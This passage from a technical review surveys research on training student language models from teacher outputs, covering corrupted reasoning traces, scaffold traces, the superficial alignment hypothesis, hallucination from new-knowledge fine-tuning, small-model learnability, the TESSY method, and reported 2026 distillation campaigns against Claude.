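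These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When Griot and colleagues updated all the weights, answer-only training failed. The 0.8B student's accuracy fell to 0.1%, and the student reached the 8,192-token limit on almost every question. The low score is mostly due to this failure to stop writing, so the LoRA runs are a better guide to how much the students had learned.

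### What in a trace does the teaching?

Li and colleagues took QwQ's traces on mathematics problems, damaged them in different ways, and trained a fresh copy of the 32B model on each damaged set. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Traces used for training | Average score | Change from untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | |
| Correct traces | 66.3 | +9.6 |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1 | +6.4 |
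| Half of all digits randomised | 64.2 | +7.5 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 | +5.3 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 | −54.0 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 | +6.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | −0.6 |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 | −7.2 |
| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5 | −12.2 |

A student that learned only from failed attempts kept two thirds of the gain. Shuffling the steps eliminated the gain, even though every step was still there and made sense by itself. Deleting the steps left a clean final solution with its explanation, and made the student worse than before training. Traces with swapped steps did even more harm, which brevity can't explain because they were about as long as the originals.

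Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and that the content of its steps hardly does. The claim about structure is well supported, but the claim about content is too strong, since training on wrong answers removed a third of the gain and fully randomising the digits made the model's performance collapse. The differences among milder kinds of damage are hard to interpret because the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by more than three percentage points. The student model could also already do arithmetic, and a weaker one might depend more on correct steps.

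The student trained on shuffled traces repeated the 2023 result in a new form. More than 92% of its answers opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. It wrote long answers that sounded like careful checking, but it solved no more problems than the untrained model. Longer answers therefore don't help by themselves. The student has to learn how each step follows from the ones before.

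For a large student, most of this again looks like elicitation. Li and colleagues got similar results when they used LoRA to change less than 5% of the model's parameters, and 7,000 traces worked about as well as 17,000. After full fine-tuning on R1's traces, the student's MMLU score went from 74.1 to 73.0. The model seems to have already had the mathematical knowledge it needed, but not the habit of working through a problem and going back over it.

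### When the trace records a search

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, found that students learned very little from traces that recorded a teacher's whole search. Each teacher was a model inside a harness, a program that calls the model many times, keeps track of the results and selects the next prompt. The student was the same size as the model inside the harness.

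The first experiments used very small networks and two toy tasks, closing nested brackets correctly and pushing a box to a target in a maze. In one harness, the model proposed a move, a checker scored the new position, and the program kept or undid the move. A student trained from scratch on these records did worse than the plain model, while one fine-tuned from the plain model performed close to it and well below the teacher. More traces, longer training and other data mixtures made little difference.

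The effect was similar but weaker in competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 31% of the problems on its own and 43.6% inside a harness that made 85 calls, collecting separate attempts and merging them in stages. A student trained to write out the whole process in one go levelled off near 36%, closing about 40% of the gap.

One likely reason, as in the arithmetic example, is that a trace helps when the student can predict each step from what it has already read. In the bracket and maze tasks, the records included the checker's scores, which estimated how often the model would succeed if it continued from each position. Estimating this properly requires trying many continuations, but the student had to produce the number in one step. R1 wrote its traces unaided, one token at a time, so its students never had to predict an outside program's output.

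Gai and colleagues also proved a version of the limit. On a map of one-way streets, a model needs only a single lookup to determine whether a street leads from one junction to another. To find out whether any route leads from the start to the destination, a harness can keep a list of the junctions reached so far and query the model about one street at a time, which takes at most $N^2$ queries for $N$ junctions. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers. If the class NL is not contained in TC⁰, as a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, no such network can solve the route problem for every map in a single pass.

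A short chain of thought doesn't change this. If the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the map's size, there are few enough possible chains for a shallow circuit to check all of them in parallel, so the chain adds no real power. The proof doesn't cover chains that grow faster, which may well include long reasoning traces. In another experiment, a model learned to simplify arithmetic expressions that needed 20 steps. Its accuracy jumped once it had learned to write 19 of the steps, and after that it matched the version with a harness.

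The other remedies that worked also gave the student more capacity for the task. A 4B student outperformed the 1.7B teacher and its harness, and on the bracket task a same-size student matched a teacher that used a simpler rule for backing up, at least on problems like those in its training data. So the result doesn't contradict DeepSeek's, but it means that a trace can contain a working method and still be too difficult for the student trained on it.

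### What the copying campaigns of 2026 show

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, describes such copying as widespread and says it helps overseas laboratories keep pace with American ones. It estimates that new defences, which restrict access to Claude's reasoning, have cut the data taken by 90 to 99 percent. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic's count of extracted reasoning tokens fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

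If the accusations are right, several capable laboratories accepted considerable trouble and risk to get Claude's text, and much of what they took was its reasoning. This fits the experiments on traces, but it is evidence of what the laboratories expected to gain rather than what they actually gained. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in presenting the threat as serious. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, who dismissed a later accusation against Alibaba as an attempt to hold back China's progress.

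Anthropic's figures all measure what left its servers, not how much of it the laboratories used for training or how much any model improved as a result. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* similarly notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI industry. The accused laboratories also do their own pretraining and reinforcement learning, so their models' scores can't isolate the effect of the copied text. Isolating it would require comparing two versions of one model, trained with and without that text. The sudden fall in extraction may offer a rougher test. If the laboratories depended heavily on Claude, their progress should slow, although they can still use the text they already have and turn to teacher models with public weights.

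## What the student's pretraining and size contribute

The same training data can help one student a lot and another hardly at all. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models of five sizes on 800 worked solutions to hard mathematics problems. Afterwards the smallest, with 3 billion weights, solved 2.5% of the 2024 AIME problems, and the largest, with 72 billion, solved 68.3%.

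Developers often attribute such differences to a better base, which Gudibande and colleagues recommended working on in 2023. "A better base" can mean more weights, better pretraining text, or more post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after pretraining). Someone who replaces an old student with a newer, larger chat model usually changes all of these at once, so they can't tell from the comparison which change mattered.

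### The argument that fine-tuning only elicits

On the strongest view of pretraining, it supplies all of a student's abilities, and a teacher's text can only bring them out. The argument runs:

1. A model sees nearly all of its training text in pretraining, so it must learn nearly all of its knowledge there.
2. A small amount of fine-tuning is enough to produce a good assistant. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues made one with about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, which can't have contained much knowledge.
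3. Training a student to state things it doesn't know mainly teaches it to make things up.
4. Fine-tuning therefore selects among abilities that the student already has, and a student that lacks an ability won't get it from a teacher's answers.

Zhou and colleagues called their version the "superficial alignment hypothesis", where alignment means training a model to behave as its users want. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) quotes their claim that "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training". On this view, alignment only teaches the model what form its answers should take. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, conjectured in a 2023 talk that fine-tuning a model on new knowledge encourages it to make things up, though there wasn't much evidence for this yet. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the conjecture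 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

The conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. Even if 1,000 examples are enough to make a good chatbot, 100,000 might still make a model better at math. LIMA's evidence also came mainly from judges who compared chat answers, and the 2023 experiment showed that such judges easily overlook a lack of ability.

Defenders of the hypothesis also mean different things by it. Some point to how few examples a model needs, others to how few weights have to change, or to how much a good prompt can do without any training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* proposes a common measure, the length of the shortest program that, with access to the model, reaches a given score on a task. In tests on SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, reaching the same strong performance took far shorter programs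 with the post-trained versions than with the pretrained ones. By this measure, elicitation is a matter of degree, and an ability that takes a long program to reach is present in a much weaker sense than one that takes a short prompt.

### More examples keep helping

If fine-tuning taught only style, extra examples should soon stop helping. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They trained each model on 100, 500, 1,000 and more examples of a task, up to 10,000 where the dataset was large enough. The tasks were school mathematics, questions that need several steps of recall, programming, and following instructions.

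Accuracy $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, so every tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If $b$ were 5, the factor would be about 1.6, and a model at 20% would reach 32% with ten times the examples and 50% with a hundred times. The law must eventually fail, since accuracy can't pass 100%. The curves for different models didn't cross, so a model that started out better at a task stayed better, which is some evidence that pretraining matters.

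Raghavendra and colleagues also compared training on LIMA's 1,000 examples with training on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. Llama 3 8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after training on the LIMA data and 46.5% after training on the mathematics data. On the multi-step questions, it scored 21% after the LIMA data and 36% after the task data. GPT-4o, acting as judge, still preferred the LIMA-trained model's mathematics answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model's only 0.24% of the time. On the multi-step questions, it preferred the more accurate model's answers, by 57% to 20%.

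To separate style from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. They also report that the total number of mathematics mistakes tracked reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors, with an $r^2$ of 0.98 against 0.93. That difference is small and comes from only four versions of a model, so the continued fall in reasoning errors is better evidence.

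These results rule out the idea that a handful of examples is enough and that everything beyond style is fixed in advance. But the training may still only have elicited abilities the models already had, by making them more reliable on the kinds of problem used in the tests. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this, writing that models improve their reasoning, "or learn to apply it effectively".

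They also report that a model already trained on multi-step questions made better use of new facts than the base model did. However, it was ahead before it was taught any of those facts, scoring 32% against the base model's 8% on questions about 100 news events from after its pretraining.

### How a student learns to guess

A stronger teacher has usually learned more facts than its student, so some of its answers will be new to the student. Suppose a teacher correctly answers 100 questions about where people were born, and the student can already answer 60 of them. Training on those 60 strengthens the useful habit of recalling the city and naming it. For the other 40, the student has nothing to recall. It can lower its loss by memorising each person's city, or by learning to name a plausible city whenever it can't recall the right one. Of these two, only the habit of naming a plausible city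 carries over to new people. The student also learns never to answer "I don't know", because the teacher never did.

If the student then gets 100 new questions, can again answer 60 without guessing, and guesses among 50 plausible cities for each of the other 40, it will get about 61 right and make about 39 false statements. If the training responses had been "I don't know" for the 40 unfamiliar people, an ideal student would give 60 right answers and respond "I don't know" to the other questions. Filtering out the teacher's mistakes wouldn't prevent the false statements, because the teacher made no mistakes in this example.

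Gekhman and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and facts taken from Wikidata, such as who founded a company. To find out which questions the model could answer correctly, they asked each one in ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was true of 36% of the facts. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

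The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the others, and leaving the unknown facts out of training made almost no difference. By 50 passes it had learned all of them and was less accurate on the test questions, which covered other facts. The results roughly fit a straight line,

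$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the share made up of unknown ones. Learning a tenth of the training set therefore adds about 0.7 points if the facts were familiar and costs about 0.8 if they were new.

When the training set held only unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On the facts the model had known best, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Training also harmed answers to kinds of question that weren't in the training data. For example, training on where places are could lead to false answers about who founded what. One possible reason, which *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes from other research, is that a model that has learned new facts becomes more likely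 to give them as answers even where they are irrelevant.

Gekhman and colleagues then tried the remedy from the worked example on a training set where half the facts were unknown, replacing the answers to that half with "I don't know". The model now answered only 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all the questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong ones from 57% to 22%. Many developers would accept that trade, but the model would score lower on a benchmark that counts only right answers.

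The experiment used one model and short factual answers that no teacher model had written, and the harm appeared only after many passes over the training data. Imitation runs usually make just a few passes, so they probably do limited damage but leave most of the new facts unlearned. This still supports the view that training on a teacher's answers is a poor way to add knowledge to a student.

Gekhman and colleagues found that training a model on the facts it knew best gave an accuracy of 40.5%, while training it on facts it got right only some of the time gave 43.6%. The format was the same in both cases, so they concluded that the choice of examples affects how well a model can use what it already knows. This result doesn't support the view that a pretrained model has only style left to learn.

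### An older and a newer model with the same solutions

To test what pretraining text contributes, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two models on their 800 solutions. Both models had 32 billion weights and the same architecture, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had better pretraining text than its predecessor, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, particularly in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, the older model solved 9.2% of the 2024 AIME problems and the newer one 63.3%. On the easier MATH-500, they scored 65.2% and 95.6%.

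The newer model scored 16.5% on the AIME before training, so it gained about 47 points. Ye and colleagues don't give a starting score for the older model, but it finished at 9.2%, so it gained at most 9.2 points. The same 800 solutions therefore raised the newer model's score at least five times as much.

Ye and colleagues conclude that a few good demonstrations are enough once pretraining has supplied the knowledge. Recent models are pretrained on much more mathematics. By their figures, Llama 3's pretraining included 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning, about twice the size of Llama 2's entire corpus. The amount of fine-tuning data mattered much less. The newer model reached 57.5% on the AIME with 400 solutions and 69.6% with 2,000. Their set of 800 solutions took more work than you might expect from its size, because the researchers selected the problems from tens of millions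 and kept only ones that strong models often failed.

This comparison is the most direct test of pretraining text so far, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect, because both students were already chat models and the newer one may also have benefited from better post-training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) partly addresses this by training a base model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 20,000 mathematics traces. Its AIME score rose from 8.0% to 51.3% and its MATH-500 score from 65.7% to 92.1%, so a student with Qwen2.5's pretraining can evidently make large gains without earlier post-training. Its MATH-500 score had dropped to 52.9% after the first 20 training steps, so stopping there would have made the traces look harmful.

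It is also unclear whether the older model would have caught up with more data. The elicitation view predicts that it wouldn't, or would only do so slowly. If 100,000 solutions could close most of the gap, fine-tuning would be teaching the model mathematics it hadn't learned in pretraining.

### Size, and the small-model learnability gap

Ye and colleagues compared five students that came from one release and differed mainly in size, so their results show the effect of size more clearly. Most of the benefit came by 32 billion weights. Going from 32 to 72 billion raised the AIME score only from 63.3% to 68.3%, while the MATH-500 score fell from 95.6% to 94.8%.

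Larger students also seem to need far fewer examples. The 32B student passed 60% on the AIME with 800 solutions, while the 7B student in *OpenThoughts* needed about a million traces to reach that score. The two groups used different problems, so the exact ratio means little, but the difference is very large. Traces may mostly elicit a way of working that a large student already has, while a small student may have to learn more of it from the examples.

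A small student may also do better with a teacher that is smaller or writes shorter solutions. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) (a different team from the one that scrambled QwQ's traces) fine-tuned ten chat models on solutions to problems in the MATH dataset. One comparison used long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other used solutions from the 72B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The table gives each Qwen student's average score on five mathematics tests after training.

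| Qwen2.5 student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion weights did better with short traces, and larger ones did better with long traces. Four Llama students followed the same pattern. Li and colleagues called this the small-model learnability gap. The evidence on teacher size is weaker. For 3B students, the larger teacher was already level or slightly ahead, and some of the differences are too small to be meaningful, since one AIME problem changes the five-test average by two thirds of a point. Most of the Qwen students were also at least as large as the 3B teacher, so we would expect them to learn more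 from the 72B one.

Small students trained on long traces sometimes repeated themselves and couldn't stop. A 3B Qwen student averaged 3,385 tokens per answer after training on long traces, compared with 576 after short ones. Li and colleagues therefore proposed Mix Distillation, which combines one part long traces with four parts short ones, or one part solutions from a large teacher with four parts from a small one. With mixed trace lengths, the 3B student's average score was 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short traces alone, and its answers averaged 1,249 tokens.

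Further tests in the same paper suggest that size isn't the whole explanation. A 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than a general model of the same size, and base models had a larger gap than chat models. Pretraining text and earlier post-training both seem to affect how well a small student learns from hard traces. DeepSeek's more successful 1.5B student also started from a model specialised in mathematics, and it had 800,000 training samples, compared with about 5,000 for the students here.

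### What the students scored before training

Comparing two trained students doesn't show whether training helped either one. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) reran Li and colleagues' experiments with the published code and data, and also reported each student's score before training. In most configurations, training lowered the student's score.

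A 3B student might score 50 before training, 43 after training on short traces and 40 after training on long ones. Both kinds of trace made it worse, but the short ones did less harm. Without the first score, it would look as if the student had learned better from short traces. The learnability gap in mathematics may therefore reflect which text harms a small chat model least, more than what the model can learn.

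Earlier post-training probably explains much of the harm. The students had already been trained extensively to answer questions, and may have learned little from around 5,000 more solutions. Kajitsuka and colleagues do not establish the exact mechanism, but they list forgetting and an unfamiliar style of reasoning among the possible causes.

Kajitsuka and colleagues also found another explanation for the success of Mix Distillation. Li and colleagues had used batches ten times as large for the students trained on mixtures as for the other students. A model updates its weights once per batch, so over the same two passes through the data, the students trained on mixtures received a tenth as many updates, and their weights probably changed less. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used the larger batches to train a 7B student on only the large teacher's solutions, it did at least as well as a student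 trained on the mixture. They tested only one student, which was larger than the 3B models in the original results, but the finding leaves little reason to credit the mixing itself.

A further experiment tested whether strong teachers really are bad for small students, using tasks where the students had more to gain. It used 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 points on average. Training now helped consistently on 11 of the tasks in the comparison of a 14B teacher with a 72B one, and on 10 in the comparison of short traces with long ones. On a bracket-matching task, for example, the 1.5B student's score rose from 1% to 13% with the smaller teacher and to about 50% with the larger one.

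The larger teacher's advantage on that task came mostly from the number of examples. Out of 150 training problems, the 72B teacher solved 90 and the 14B teacher solved 49, and only correct solutions went into the training data. When Kajitsuka and colleagues limited both training sets to problems that both teachers had solved, the average difference between the teachers' students shrank from 18.5 points to about 3. Li and colleagues had applied the same restriction, which allows a fair comparison of solution quality but removes a practical benefit of a stronger teacher, correct solutions to more problems.

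The learnability gap remained on 8 of the 11 tasks that benefited in the comparison of teacher sizes, where the smallest students still did better with the smaller teacher. In the comparison of long and short traces, it remained on only 2 of 10. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four tasks with three random seeds and found no consistent gap, but they had chosen tasks that showed no clear gap to begin with. The eight tasks with a gap between teacher sizes still need repeating, especially because each test had only about 100 questions.

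Two other tasks had teacher leads just under the 30-point cutoff. On multi-step arithmetic, the 0.5B student rose from 27% to 58% with the 14B teacher and to 89% with the 72B one. The small student learned more from the larger teacher, which is the opposite of a learnability gap. On counting objects, the 7B student started at 82% and fell to between 40% and 56% with every teacher. Kajitsuka and colleagues advise checking first that training improves on the student's starting score, and preferring the better teacher only if it does and the teachers differ substantially.

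### What a teacher adds as the data grows

A developer who already has a large set of good responses may not need a teacher. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, compared ordinary fine-tuning on the public dataset Tulu 3 with distillation in the older sense, where the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. They did this matching partly on the dataset's responses and partly on the student's own. The teacher was Llama 3.1 70B, which they had first fine-tuned on the same examples as the student. The table gives averages over five tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following.

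| Examples | 1B fine-tuned | 1B distilled | 3B fine-tuned | 3B distilled | 8B fine-tuned | 8B distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 26.9 | 29.3 | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| 80,000 | 24.1 | 24.2 | 36.6 | 36.1 | 48.7 | 48.2 |
| 939,000 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 40.7 | 40.8 | 51.6 | 51.5 |

With 10,000 examples, distillation was ahead by at most 2.4 points on average, less than the "up to 5%" that Liu and colleagues mention in their text. The advantage had mostly disappeared by about 80,000 examples. They attribute this to the teacher having been trained on the same examples, so that its probabilities gave the student little information beyond what was in the responses. When they switched to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a teacher with much more post-training, the 8B student gained about 4 points even with the full dataset.

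The same runs isolate the effect of size fairly well. The 8B student and the 70B teacher came from the same family of base models and learned from the same 939,000 examples, but the teacher averaged 66.4 and the student 51.6. Neither method brought the student up to the teacher's average.

These results also bear on the elicitation argument. As the 8B student's fine-tuning data grew from 10,000 to 939,000 examples, its score for following instructions rose from 49.0 to 69.5, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam whose questions depend on knowledge, fell from 38.4 to 34.7.

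Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of earlier post-training. They distilled into an 8B base model and into a copy that they had already fine-tuned on the same data. The fine-tuned copy usually did better, but its lead almost vanished with the full dataset. Although the two models had the same size and pretraining, the copy had trained on the examples for twice as long, so some of its lead may come from the extra passes.

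Small students gained most when good data was scarce. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of difficult school science questions, the 1B student scored 26.7% after fine-tuning on 1,100 existing questions, about what guessing would get. Liu and colleagues then had a 70B model write and answer 100,000 similar questions. After training on those and then distilling on the original set, the 1B student scored 70.3%. The 8B student improved much less, from 78.0% to 85.7%, with the teacher at 91.4%. A 1B model can evidently learn a good deal from a 70B teacher when the answers are short and it trains on about twenty times as many examples as in the mathematics experiments where small students fell behind.

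## Why a stronger teacher's text can lower a student's scores

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which gained so much from QwQ's traces, was an ordinary chat model with no established way of reasoning at length that the training could disrupt. Many of the small open models that developers now want to improve are already reasoning models, trained, usually on large unpublished datasets, to work through problems in a particular way. Fine-tuning these models on another model's text has repeatedly lowered their scores, even when the other model was better at the task.

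One reason a stronger teacher's text may lower a student's scores is that the loss doesn't distinguish tokens that carry the method from tokens that only reflect the teacher's phrasing. Suppose the teacher opens with "We need to", but the student nearly always opens with "Okay, let's see" and gives "We" a probability of 1%. The loss on "We" is then 4.6. If the student gives a key token of the solution a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is only 0.7, so training at first pushes much harder on the opening word than on the method.

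### A better programmer as teacher

In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that is good at programming, to teach the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. They took 80,000 programming-contest prompts (37,000 of them distinct) from public datasets and replaced the existing responses with new ones, produced in several ways. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of responses for up to nine passes. They tested the copies on two recent editions of LiveCodeBench and two harder collections of contest problems, LiveCodeBench-Pro and OJBench. TESSY, in the last row, is their own method.

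| Who wrote the training responses | LiveCodeBench-V5 | LiveCodeBench-V6 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.1 | 49.6 | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| Student (teacher picked the best of five) | 54.6 | 48.0 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| Student, after seeing the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 43.4 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's final answer | 47.9 | 43.4 | 24.4 | 12.5 |
| Student's reasoning, teacher's final answer | 35.3 | 33.1 | 21.4 | 14.0 |
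| Half by the teacher, half by the student | 45.5 | 40.6 | 22.0 | 11.9 |
| Teacher only | 41.3 | 36.6 | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| TESSY | 62.9 | 55.4 | 36.7 | 25.4 |

Training on the teacher's responses alone lowered the student's LiveCodeBench-V5 score by 14 points and its OJBench score by more than half. Its score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell by four points, but its 2024 AIME score stayed at about 77%, so it had not lost its general reasoning ability.

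The training was heavy, with nine passes over the data and a learning rate five times the peak that OLMo 2's developers used for supervised fine-tuning. But that can't be the whole cause, because the same training on the student's own best answers left all four programming scores within two points of where they started. Wrong answers in the data can't be the whole cause either. Huang and colleagues didn't filter the programs for correctness, but they did filter a smaller set of 3,000 science questions, and training on the teacher's correct answers to those still lowered the student's GPQA score by five points.

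### Capability tokens and style tokens

Huang and colleagues blame style. They divide the tokens of a response into capability tokens, which bear directly on solving the task (code, numbers, steps of the argument), and style tokens, which set a tone or connect one thought to the next ("wait", "but", "okay, let's see"). Write $C$ and $S$ for the positions of the two kinds, $q_i$ for the distribution that the training text follows at position $i$, and $p_{\theta,i}$ for the student's distribution there. The loss then splits into

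$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i \in C} \mathrm{KL}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_{\theta,i}\big) + \sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_{\theta,i}\big).$$

Only the first sum should help with the task. If the student writes the style tokens, $q_i$ and $p_{\theta,i}$ are the same at those positions when training starts, so the second sum is about zero and the style tokens barely change the weights.

TESSY (short for Teacher–Student Cooperation Data Synthesis) produces text of this kind by having the two models take turns:

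1. The student writes up to 20 tokens.
2. A small model, the boundary predictor, finds the first capability token among them. The program deletes that token and everything after it.
3. The teacher reads the text so far and continues for up to 20 tokens. A second predictor finds the first style token, and the program again deletes from there on.
4. The turn passes to the other model whenever the program has deleted something. If it hasn't, the same model carries on.
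5. Once the reasoning is complete, the student writes the final answer alone.

On a problem about deleting palindromes from a string, for instance, the student wrote "Okay, let's see" and "For example", and the teacher wrote the formula that solves the problem. Overall, the teacher wrote about 78% of the tokens. To train the predictors, Huang and colleagues had the teacher mark the style phrases in 100,000 fragments of reasoning, though 500 were nearly enough.

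The student trained on this text improved on all four programming tests, including from 55.1 to 62.9 on LiveCodeBench-V5 and from 18.8 to 25.4 on OJBench. Its scores fell at first and didn't recover until the third pass, so a developer who stopped earlier would have concluded that TESSY also lowered scores.

Several simpler remedies failed. Asking the teacher to match the style of a sample of the student's writing produced final answers that looked right to human readers, but training on them still made the student much worse. Training with LoRA lowered the student's scores more than full fine-tuning did. Marking the new data with its own system prompt, and using that prompt again in testing, recovered a few points but still left the student below its starting scores.

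Huang and colleagues suggest a general trend in which more teacher text does more harm, but their own table fits it only loosely. On both LiveCodeBench editions, the worst student had learned from its own reasoning and the teacher's final answers, which are by far the shorter part. In TESSY too, having the teacher write the final answer lowered the student's scores, from 36.7 to 24.4 on LiveCodeBench-Pro and from 25.4 to 11.9 on OJBench. Scores were almost the same, 24.4 and 12.5, when the student wrote the final answer after reasoning written entirely by the teacher. The gains appeared only when the student helped write both parts.

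Length may also play a role. With a limit of 40,000 tokens per response, GPT-OSS-120B scored 11 points lower on OJBench than the TESSY mixture, and it needed 64,000 tokens to score slightly higher. The students had the same 40,000-token limit in testing, so one that had learned to write responses as long as GPT-OSS's would often reach the limit before finishing. But length doesn't explain the differences between teachers. TESSY shortened DeepSeek-R1's responses by about 8,900 tokens and GPT-OSS's by about 7,600, yet its lead over teacher-only training was only 3.5 points with R1, compared with about 17 with GPT-OSS. Vocabulary doesn't explain them either, since the two teachers' word choices were equally far from the student's by the paper's measure. With Qwen3-235B, a large model related to the student, TESSY's lead was 1.1 points.

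The harm also depends on the student. For an 8B Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, training on GPT-OSS's text alone raised the LiveCodeBench-V5 score from 34.7 to 38.3, and TESSY raised it to 52.1. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger relative of Qwen3-8B, also gained a point or two from the teacher's text. Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B's scores fell because its makers had trained it more thoroughly than the Llama model, so it had more ability to lose.

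### Chat answers that lowered mathematics scores

In May 2026, another group of researchers found that scores could fall sharply after training on text unrelated to the tests. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek chat models on various teachers' answers to the everyday requests in the Alpaca dataset. The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and on olympiad problems, and the drops on MATH-500 were larger for harder problems. The training seems to have damaged extended reasoning but not knowledge, since MMLU answers take a single token while competition problems need long solutions.

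The researchers used 200 problems per test, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for scores near 50%. The large drops are therefore believable, but the scores are too imprecise to rank student-teacher pairs with similar results. The researchers considered four explanations for the drops.

Part of the drop in scores comes from students imitating a weaker model. Llama 3.1 8B was poor at mathematics and, as a teacher, caused much of the drop. But Qwen students' scores also fell after they learned from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are much stronger models. A line fitted through the student-teacher pairs predicted a substantial loss even when student and teacher were equally good. That fit depended heavily on the Llama models, and without them the correlation fell to 0.39.

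The damage correlated only weakly with how surprising the student found the teachers' answers, which is evidence against the explanation that surprising text lowers scores by changing the student's weights erratically. Surprise is usually measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the student is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher had a higher perplexity than its chat answers but did much less harm.

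Another possible explanation is that the training acts like random noise in the weights, which would make the student worse at everything. To test this, the researchers trained the student on an even mix of its own answers, with "mode A" in the prompt, and the teacher's answers, with "mode B". The student solved mathematics problems as well as before in mode A but did worse in mode B, so the same weights could still solve them. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the Qwen students again got worse only in mode B, but the 70B Llama student got worse in both modes.

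They favoured the remaining explanation, that the student had taken on a style in which it reasons badly. By style they meant its habits of phrasing, of breaking a problem into steps and of checking. Qwen models, for example, normally set out their mathematics with headings and formulas, but stopped doing so after training on Llama's answers. The best evidence is that a small amount of further training on chat answers unrelated to the tests, which the student had written before it was trained on the teacher's text, usually restored most of its mathematical ability. Starting its solutions with some of its own earlier writing also helped.

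An odd tone does little harm. A student trained on its own answers, written in the manner of a pirate, hardly got worse at mathematics. Qwen3 models that learned the teacher's chat answers with their reasoning mode switched off kept much more of their mathematical ability once the researchers switched it back on. Style apparently does damage only when the student trains on the kind of text in which it works through problems.

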